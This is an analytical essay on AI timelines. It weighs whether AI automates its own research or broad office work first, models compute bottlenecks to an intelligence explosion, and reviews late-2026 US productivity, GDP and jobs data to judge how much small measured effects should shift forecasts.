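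Labor affects output much more than R&D does. Labor's output elasticity in the United States is about 0.6, which means that 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.6 percent. Erdil and Barnett estimate R&D's elasticity at around a fifth of that. If AI doubled the supply of labor, output would rise by about 52 percent even with no extra capital, while doubling R&D would raise it by about 9 percent. Erdil and Barnett also consider the case where research causes all growth in total factor productivity. R&D's elasticity is then about 0.3, and doubling R&D raises output by 23 percent, still less than half as much as doubling labor.

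They agree that a technology that fully automated R&D and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim the same technology would be worth more in other jobs. The United States spends about twenty times as much on all labor as on R&D labor, and a firm that does research captures only part of the benefit, because other firms learn from it.

These figures are good evidence about where most of AI's economic value lies, but weaker evidence about which work AI takes over first. They average over car makers, drug companies and many other industries, and AI research has progressed far faster than that average. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two thirds every year. An AI company can also keep a better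 training method secret and capture most of the benefit itself.

Suppose a company can use a block of chips either to sell $1 billion of AI services or to release its next model three months earlier. If the model will add $8 billion a year to the company's revenue, the three months are worth $2 billion, and the company should use the chips for research. At $3 billion a year, they are worth only $750 million, and it should sell the services. The company can't work out which case it is in from the share of past growth that came from R&D.

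### What a researcher has to be able to do

The order of automation depends more on the abilities that research requires. If research mostly required mathematics and coding, which AI is good at, a scientist's job might be easier to automate than a shop assistant's. Erdil and Barnett checked what research involves using O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks it lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 common research occupations and found that much of the work required someone to be physically present or to manage complex projects on a computer.

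An AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over many routine jobs, such as those of estate agents and IT staff, well before it fully replaces researchers.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI research involves little physical work such as preparing tissue samples. O\*NET is not much help either, because its closest occupation to an AI company's researcher has tasks as vague as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults and keeping large clusters of chips working. It also points out that benchmarks miss much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. So the argument about physical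 work mostly fails for AI research, but the argument about long, messy projects still applies.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) makes the narrower claim that AI research shouldn't be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Even if that's true, research could still be automated first if AI companies put the most effort into automating it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that these companies also have unmatched data on their own work.

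Erdil's own view of costs may strengthen this reply. He expects the first AIs that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the human brains they replace, which would make them scarce and expensive. If one cost $200,000 a year to run, a company would save money by using it to replace a researcher who earns $500,000, but not a bookkeeper who earns $60,000. AI researchers are among the best-paid people who work at a computer, so they would be among the first worth replacing.

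Evidence from inside the companies also supports the view that AI will change research early. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that research will be among the last jobs to change. But Erdil and Barnett's claim is about the whole job, and the remaining 74 percent may include most of the tasks they consider hard. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The increase doesn't show that AI can do the rest of a researcher's job before it can do most office jobs.

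The step from "can do research" to "can do most jobs" also faces a more basic objection. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow ones. For instance, an AI might become very good at making training cheaper, because a computer can check each attempt, but remain mediocre at negotiating contracts, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

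This helps explain why the economic effects could be small before AI automates research, but it also weakens the case for short timelines. Strong AGI requires the broad abilities too. If those depend on data that AI companies can't easily get, algorithms could improve very fast for years without producing strong AGI. A research-first forecast with a short timeline therefore depends on the narrow abilities coming first and quickly leading to the broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible because an AI that is only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

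### Ideas and experiments

Even a company with an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to test their ideas. If a laboratory has enough computing power for ten experiments a week and already has ten good ideas to try, having a thousand would not let it test any more each week. The AI researchers also use computing power that could have run experiments. Inference Magazine concludes that it makes sense to run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of the best humans.

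But better researchers can get more out of the same computing power by choosing the most promising ideas, designing smaller tests and stopping failed runs early. How well extra research labor makes up for a lack of experiments again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, extra labor alone can raise research output only up to a ceiling, as with weak links, and if σ is 0, it adds nothing unless experiments increase too.

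Erdil and Barnett found no good estimate for AI research. As an example, they used an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The usual formula for the speed of progress is

$$\text{speed} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where E is the number of experiments, L is the amount of research labor, and both start at 1. The halves mean that the two inputs matter equally at the start. When σ is 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. With ten times as much labor, L^ρ is about 0.37, its average with 1 is about 0.69, and the formula gives a speed of 2.4. With unlimited labor, L^ρ falls to zero, the average is 0.5, and the speed is 5.

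| Research labor, with experiments fixed | Speed of progress if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 0.83 | If σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | Unlimited |

At 0.7, the feedback loop also weakens as it runs. Suppose that 1 percent more research effort eventually makes AI 3 percent more efficient, which is generous, and that each 1 percent gain in efficiency allows 1 percent more AI researchers to run on the same chips. At first, 1 percent more researchers add half a percent to research effort, so a 1 percent improvement in AI leads to another of 1.5 percent and progress accelerates. Once there are five times as many researchers, 1 percent more add only a third of a percent, so a 1 percent improvement leads to another of just 1 percent, and after that the loop fades. This matches Erdil and Barnett's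 statement that a takeoff driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Even with a ceiling of 5, AI as a whole could progress about three times as fast as normal if algorithms improved five times as fast and computing power kept growing at its usual pace. In *AI 2027*, the research multiplier is 4 when the superhuman coder arrives, which is below the ceiling, but it later reaches 10 and then 50. A value of 0.7 would therefore allow the start of the scenario's takeoff but rule out the rest, unless experiments also became much more plentiful.

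Tom Davidson argues that they would. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the example above, making AI 1 percent more efficient would then mean 1 percent more researchers and 1 percent more experiments. Research effort would rise by a full 1 percent each time, so the loop would never weaken.

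That answer works only if experiments on small models are informative about large ones. If researchers need tests close in size to the largest models, better algorithms don't help, because companies use the gains to train even more capable models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, while progress in algorithms has not slowed. This is good evidence against the most severe form of the bottleneck, in which extra researchers add nothing. It is weaker evidence against a value like 0.7, because AI companies hired many more researchers over the same period, and at 0.7 those researchers would have partly made up for the shortage of experiments.

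He has other reasons to distrust the figure from manufacturing. Such estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, but a takeoff would multiply research labor by thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. That improvement alone would exceed a ceiling of 5, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

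Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance to a different event, in which algorithms improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He calls his arguments against a software takeoff "not very strong". So both think a takeoff from software alone is possible but less likely than not.

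Data from the AI companies don't settle the matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided research between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that the two are easy to substitute: if researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company uses about 26 percent more computing power per researcher. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

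The two results lead to opposite conclusions, even though both come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

Estimates of the returns to research have the same problem. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, where any value above 1 means that progress would accelerate after full automation. With no other constraints, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But these estimates treat researchers as the only input. Ho and Whitfill (2025) find in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that allowing for computing power cuts the returns by about a factor of three, to below 1. Their calculation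 uses a σ of exactly 1, so a lower value would make a takeoff even harder. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to test how much computing power matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model from October, leaves the effect of limited experiments for future work.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop was by 2026. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of AI ability on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude models gained 16 points from early 2025 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a 2026 model made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and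 colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain acceleration at that time, but it seemed to be getting stronger.

However, a forecast of fast progress doesn't have to rely on software alone. Revenue and investors' money already pay for about 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips. That growth can't continue indefinitely in an ordinary economy, because chips would eventually absorb too much of national income. Erdil expects large increases in computing power to come from an economy that AI has already accelerated. The research-first view depends on AI automating research before companies run out of money for chips, but Erdil expects the money to run short first.

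### Growth before strong AGI

Years before Erdil and Barnett wrote, Paul Christiano predicted that the economy would speed up before the most powerful AI arrived. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of AGI first. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he writes that these weaker systems "will already have radically transformed the world" by the time powerful AGI exists.

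Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require output to grow by about 19 percent a year, more than five times its usual rate. His prediction is about how gradually AI improves and spreads. It would hold even if AI replaced researchers first, as long as ordinary firms could use each generation of AI before a much better one appeared.

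*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises the objection that AI may not show up in GDP until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. A reply uses simple arithmetic to show why a four-year doubling would still come first. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, human output stays constant at 100, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
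|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a year between years 5 and 6. Over the four years before that, it rises from 101 to 200, and a little ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. Christiano's condition holds, but most of the growth comes near the end. AI adds only 0.8 percentage points to growth in year 1 and 2.4 in year 2, four years before the one-year doubling is complete.

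The 19 percent is thus an average over four years, and the model implies much lower growth at the start. If the first one-year doubling were complete at the end of 2030, AI should have added about 2.4 points to world growth in 2026. If it came two years later, AI's contribution in 2026 would have been under a third of a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The model also leaves out weak links and slow adoption, which would hold down growth in the early years. Kokotajlo objects in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up at all.

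Erdil and Barnett expect a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, meaning that AI will change a large share of the economy and nearly everyone will notice. They predict that waves of automation will put many people out of work and change public opinion about AI before economic growth or technological progress becomes explosive. They expect this to take at least several years, and perhaps decades.

That makes economic figures some of the best available evidence about timelines. Erdil estimated that AI would have to earn about $20 trillion a year to replace remote workers worldwide. In April 2025, he calculated that the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same exponential rate. He expected growth to slow, so his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about twenty years away. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures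 Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also extrapolates revenue, but treats the result as only a small part of the evidence.

On the broad-automation view, strong AGI by 2030 would require mass displacement of office workers and a sharp rise in output within the next few years, starting well before AI could run research by itself. If neither happens, someone who holds this view should push the expected date back. The disruption would have to come first and would last several years, so each year without it moves the earliest possible date back by roughly a year.

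## What do the economic statistics show at the end of 2026?

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent from July to September 2026, the fastest pace in six years, but it grew only 2.4 percent over the full year, close to its average since 1947. The fast quarter is therefore not clear evidence that AI has begun to raise productivity.

Both figures come from *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published on December 8. They cover the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, private households and nonprofit organizations. An annual rate is how much growth there would be if a quarter's pace lasted a year. The actual increase over the three months was about 1.2 percent.

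| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Previous business cycle, late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

### A fast quarter in an ordinary year

Productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was at a 2.1 percent rate in the second quarter (Mutikani, 2026). For the year to come to 2.4 percent, the two quarters before that must have averaged about 1.3 percent, which is slower than in the sluggish cycle before the pandemic. It's hard to believe that AI did so little over the winter and so much by late summer. Firms often sell more for a few months before they hire anyone, which temporarily raises output per hour. Productivity last grew as fast as it did in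 the third quarter in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

Productivity estimates for the same quarter also change. On October 30, the economist Dean Baker expected third-quarter productivity growth of slightly over 2 percent, based on the first GDP estimate, published a day earlier (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). BLS first reported 3.6 percent, then revised it to 4.9 percent a month later.

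Most of that last change came from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised real GDP growth from a 3.4 percent rate to 4.3 percent. Growth in current dollars rose by less, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so about a third of the upward revision to real growth came from lower estimates of inflation and the rest from higher estimates of spending. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) adds that software accounted for much of the revision to investment, mainly because BEA had new data on software prices. Reported productivity growth therefore rose between November and December partly because BEA revised its estimates of software prices.

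The longer averages are steadier but harder to interpret. Output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year for nearly seven years, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous cycle, which leaves it about 5 percent higher than the old pace would have. That is a real improvement, but the period starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the surge of 2020, when restaurants and hotels laid off many workers whose measured output per hour was low. The comparison also makes recent growth look stronger because the previous cycle began with the financial crisis. Recent growth is a tenth of a percentage point above the average since 1947.

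Total factor productivity would at least separate gains due to better methods from gains due to extra equipment, but BLS publishes it only once a year and has not yet released a figure for 2026.

### The labor share

Workers received 52.7 percent of the nonfarm business sector's output as pay and benefits in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This statistic best fits a story of automation, because if software takes over people's tasks, income should move from workers to the owners of software and chips. Over the past year, hourly compensation rose only 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent.

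But the labor share has been falling since the early 2000s, and a drop doesn't show whether profits rose because companies replaced workers or for some other reason. A chip shortage, for example, raises chip companies' profits, and the war with Iran has raised energy prices, which helps American oil producers.

The same profits also raised the release's figure for productivity growth at nonfinancial corporations, which was 5.0 percent over the year, twice the rate for the nonfarm business sector as a whole. The accounts measure these corporations' output by adding up their wages, profits and other income, so a surge in profits raises it directly. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1 percent.

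### What AI spending adds to GDP

GDP has been as erratic as productivity. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows quarterly growth since early 2025 ranging from 0.1 to 4.3 percent. The economy grew roughly 2.2 percent over the four quarters to September 2026, barely above the 2 percent forecasters usually expect.

AI's effect on these figures is easiest to see in investment. In the first estimate for the third quarter, spending on information processing equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate and software spending at 9.6 percent, as Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Epoch AI's research collection *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

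Much of the equipment comes from abroad, though, and BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted from it.

Buying foreign servers doesn't change GDP, because the purchase is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Analysts at the firm Euler put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points, and Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) wrongly concludes from this that AI investment is holding the American economy back. If Euler and Chinn are both about right, AI investment also added around 1.5 points, and the two cancel.

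The rest is mostly work done in the United States, such as pouring concrete, wiring buildings and installing power equipment. Chinn's comparison leaves out data center construction, so the net effect is somewhat above zero. For the first three quarters of 2025, the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune (2026).

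Some of this may have displaced other activity. Baker notes that construction outside data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, that builders in several regions can't find workers, and that real spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. If an electrician working on a data center would otherwise have wired a warehouse, the work adds only the difference in value between the two jobs to GDP.

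AI also raises GDP through the stock market, because people spend more when they feel richer. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that stock gains caused about half of the 2 percent growth in consumer spending in 2025. Consumer spending is about two thirds of GDP, so stock gains would have added up to 0.7 points to GDP growth. Only part of those gains came from AI stocks, but that part could still have added more than the data centers did.

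All of these effects can occur without anyone getting useful work out of AI. Gains from using AI appear when the same people produce more or better goods and services in the same hours. The broad-automation view expects these gains, but neither the investment figures nor the stock market measures them.

### Nvidia's missing income

Researchers at Epoch AI were suspicious because AI investment and imports cancelled out almost perfectly. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that the statistics leave out most of what Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, earns in the United States.

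Suppose Nvidia pays a manufacturer in Taiwan $10,000 to make a chip. Nvidia sells the chip to a foreign server maker for $40,000, and an American data center buys the finished server for $50,000. Nvidia has earned $30,000 for design work done in the United States, so American GDP should rise by $30,000. The table shows what the statistics record instead.

| | What the accounts should record | What they do record |
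|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports by Nvidia | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The statistics omit the export because the chip never leaves an American port, so it isn't listed on any customs form. It doesn't count as an export of intellectual property either, because nobody pays Nvidia separately for the design. Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple, for example, marks up its phones after they enter the country, so the markup counts as American output.

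Epoch AI estimates that GDP growth over the year to mid-2026 was understated by about 0.3 percentage points, using Nvidia's US operating profit as a proxy for the missing amount. The proxy is rough, since some chips may enter the country at cost, and profit leaves out some of Nvidia's American expenses. But BEA confirmed that it lacks data on such sales. These sales should already count as exports under international guidelines, but BEA took five years to apply the guidelines the last time they changed.

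Gross domestic income is a partial check on the estimate, because it adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending and so includes Nvidia's earnings. If the missing export were the only discrepancy, income should be growing about 0.3 points faster than GDP. It grew 0.1 points faster in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two measures also differ for many other reasons, including income hidden from the tax authorities, so the check neither confirms nor refutes the estimate.

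BLS calculates productivity from BEA's output figures, so the error carries over. The nonfarm business sector makes up roughly three quarters of GDP, so adding 0.3 percent of GDP to its output would raise productivity growth over the year from 2.4 to about 2.8 percent. The extra growth would still come from designing and selling AI chips, not from using them.

Epoch AI also projects that the gap could approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. That would require its American profits to rise by more than $500 billion in a single year. In the year to January 2026, they were around $120 billion in total.

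Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion a year earlier by a different method. Fortune (2025) reports that the bank calculated AI had raised American output by about $160 billion since 2022. According to Slashdot's *AI's Economic Boost Isn't Showing Up in US GDP, Goldman Says*, that was 0.7 percent of GDP, of which the official figures had included only 0.2 percent. Fortune says the rest was missed because chips are treated as intermediate goods, which count only when someone buys the final product. That rule alone can't exclude much, because a server in a data center is a final product. Epoch AI's explanation is more convincing. Goldman's total comes to about a quarter of a percentage point a year over nearly three years, and it too consists of income from supplying AI infrastructure.

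### How much AI is there?

A more radical view is that the statistics measure the wrong quantity. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey treat the AI sector as a separate economy that trades with the human one. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) reports their main findings, that AI's own GDP was about $250 billion in 2025 and grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality.

Nearly all of the measured growth comes from the price adjustment. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about thirteenfold a year. By this measure, a company that spends the same amount on AI two years in a row gets about thirteen times as much in the second year. Ordinary economic accounts make such adjustments for computers, but they don't track AI prices this closely.

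The 2,600 percent figure measures growth in how much cognitive work AI can do, not in what that work is worth to buyers. If it measured value, the AI sector, which is about 0.8 percent of the American economy, would have added more than 20 points to a year's GDP growth, and no such growth occurred. A law firm whose software becomes 27 times as capable may draft somewhat better contracts, but it doesn't produce 27 times as much legal service. The weak links that limit AI's effect on output also limit the value of a larger supply of AI.

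If AI grows as fast as it does in Korinek and McKelvey's figures while measured output barely moves, then we can't reliably infer AI's economic effect from how much of it is in use, or how fast it is improving from its economic effect.

### Gains from using AI

No official statistic measures how much output comes from using AI tools, but surveys of AI use allow a rough calculation. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) reports that 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. A year later, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults, and one in five said AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. For a sample of that size, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points.

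Suppose that AI saves each of these people 5 percent of their working time, about two hours a week, and that they spend it on equally valuable work. Output per hour would then rise by 1 percent if a fifth of the workforce benefits, and by nearly 2 percent if 37 percent does. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, these gains would have added a quarter to a half of a percentage point to annual productivity growth.

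The 5 percent is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. The result may be too high because saved time doesn't always lead to more output. A worker who finishes a report two hours early may go home or have to wait for a colleague's approval. The result may also be too low because the calculation ignores work that AI agents do unattended and work that nobody would have attempted without AI. Trials of coding tools measure time saved on particular tasks, which is several steps away from a company's output.

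Some benefits would stay out of GDP even with perfect data. For example, people who use a free chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a diagnosis benefit without paying. If 150 million Americans each got $20 worth of such help a month, the total would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. At $200 a month each, it would be about 1 percent. AI companies' use of their own models for research also barely shows up in GDP.

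### Jobs

Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, which is few for an economy growing at a 4.3 percent rate, and Mutikani reports that the economy unexpectedly lost jobs in November. Over the year, nonfarm business output rose 2.6 percent while hours worked rose only 0.2 percent. Growth would look roughly like this if AI were doing the extra work.

Growth would also look like this if there were fewer people to hire. Baker mentions deportations as one reason builders can't find workers. Interest rates have also risen, and housing construction has fallen in six of the past seven quarters. A shrinking supply of workers can produce the same payroll figure as a shrinking need for them, although wages should rise faster when supply is shrinking. Real pay has grown slowly, which is some evidence against a pure shortage of workers, but it doesn't show that AI is the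 cause.

National totals could also hide a severe effect on a few occupations. Suppose 20 million people work in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming, customer support and translation, and AI eliminates 4 percent of these jobs in a year. That is 800,000 jobs, or about 67,000 a month, slightly more than the economy added each month in the third quarter. If everyone who lost a job quickly found other work, total employment would not change, though many might earn less.

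To detect this, researchers have to compare exposed occupations with others, preferably inside the same firms, so that a fall in a firm's sales affects both groups. Even a careful comparison can show that AI is changing who gets hired without showing that it has reduced total employment or raised output. If 100 programmers lose their jobs and become electricians, employment falls by 100 in the exposed group and rises by 100 in the other, so the gap between the groups widens by 200 jobs even though total employment hasn't changed.

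### How large an effect could be hidden?

Productivity grew 0.9 percentage points faster over the past year than its average in the previous business cycle, and 0.2 points faster than its average since 1947. If AI accounts for all of the 0.9-point difference, it added about 0.7 points to GDP growth, since the sector is three quarters of GDP. Nvidia's missing income adds about 0.3 points however much of the difference AI accounts for, so a reasonable range for AI's total contribution to GDP growth over the past year is 0.3 to 1 percentage point. Gains from using AI make up between 0 and 0.7 points of that total, probably in the lower half of that range, based on the survey arithmetic.

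AI could have contributed more than the top of the range, because high energy prices and rising interest rates might have pushed productivity growth below 1.5 percent without it. An effect of half a point could easily go unnoticed for a year, since BLS revised its first estimate of growth over the year from 2.1 percent to 2.4 percent a month later. A full point could also go unnoticed if something else was slowing the economy.

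If such an effect lasted several years, economists would see the higher output but could still disagree about its cause, as they can about the 5 percent gained since 2019. A 3-point effect, the low end of Inference Magazine's near-term forecast, would be much easier to detect. Total growth was about 2.2 percent, so an effect that large would mean the rest of the economy shrank by nearly 1 percent, even though consumer spending grew 2.5 percent and hours worked rose slightly.

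## How far should small measured effects change a forecast?

AI probably added between 0.3 and 1 percentage point to American growth over the year to late 2026. To decide whether such a small effect counts against short timelines, a forecaster has to compare how likely it was if short timelines are right with how likely it was if they are wrong. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the effect was equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's forecast.

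A forecaster can update by multiplying the odds of short timelines by a ratio: the probability of small effects if timelines are short, divided by their probability if timelines are long. Someone who gives short timelines one chance in three has odds of 1 to 2. If the ratio is 0.5, the odds become 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 percent. If the ratio is 0.9, the odds become 0.9 to 2, and the probability is still 31 percent. Two people who accept the same measurements can therefore draw different conclusions from them if they disagree about the ratio.

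The best guide to these probabilities is what people wrote before the 2026 figures came out, because afterward they can easily claim to have expected small economic effects.

### What rival forecasters expected in advance

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. They expect AI to change the world about as much, and about as gradually, as electricity or the internet did. Commentators have since treated the two works as opposites.

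That November, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their points of agreement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in a joint Asterisk essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

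All of them expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI exists. They think industries will hand over tasks one at a time, as they come to trust the systems and build the software and routines to use them, and that people who lose one task will usually be able to move to another. They expect automating part of AI research to speed it up, but not dramatically, because something else will become the bottleneck. They also think the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still employed to do most things.

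The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their median dates were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). If "barely" means 55 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say 95 percent, then the absence of strong AGI in early 2029 would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.58 (55/95). Small economic effects from AI at the end of 2026 have a ratio much closer to 1, because neither camp expected strong AGI by then.

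The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans at many jobs long before it does so at nearly all jobs. So the team should give small economic effects in 2026 a slightly lower probability than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

The essay is good evidence of what each camp predicted, because it recorded their predictions before the data arrived, but it isn't evidence that they are right about how AI spreads. Nobody who holds the broad-automation view took part, so the essay can't show how much small measured effects in 2026 should surprise people like Erdil and Barnett.

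### The same forecast for different reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to come slowly, whatever happens to its abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they divide the process behind those effects into steps. Researchers improve a model, a company builds products with it, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change in response. A better model speeds up only some of these steps. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

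Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company can develop strong AGI in a laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of their argument, compares chess with driving. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took two decades because engineers had to test each version on real roads before they could build a better one. If most valuable work is more like driving, companies can improve AI at that work only by putting it to use, so wide use has to come before strong AGI. Erdil and Barnett also expect wide use first, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer to arrive. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the timescale for transformative effects as "over decades".

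Kokotajlo and his coauthors expect AI's economic effects to be small for now because strong AGI does not exist yet, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same because organizations change slowly. Figures from 2026 can't show which explanation is right, since both predict small effects that year. The two groups disagree about what would happen after AI takes over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain, though they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

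### A worked example

The following illustrative numbers divide the possibilities into three: short timelines in which AI automates research first, short timelines in which AI takes over many ordinary jobs first, and long timelines. "Small effects" means that AI adds no more than about a percentage point to annual US economic growth through the end of 2026, and a "boom" is anything larger.

| | Short timelines, research first | Short timelines, broad automation first | Long timelines |
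|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Probability of small effects in this case | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The two multiplied | 0.170 | 0.045 | 0.618 |
| Probability after small effects | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Probability after a boom instead | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The three products add up to about 0.83, which is the overall probability of small effects. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. The combined probability of short timelines falls from 0.35 to 0.26.

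All of that loss comes from the case where broad automation comes first, whose probability drops by almost ten percentage points. The research-first case gains slightly, because small effects have a probability of 0.85 in that case, a little above the overall 0.83. A forecaster who considers only research-first short timelines and long timelines possible should hardly change their forecast, because the likelihood ratio between the two is 0.85 divided by 0.95, or 0.89.

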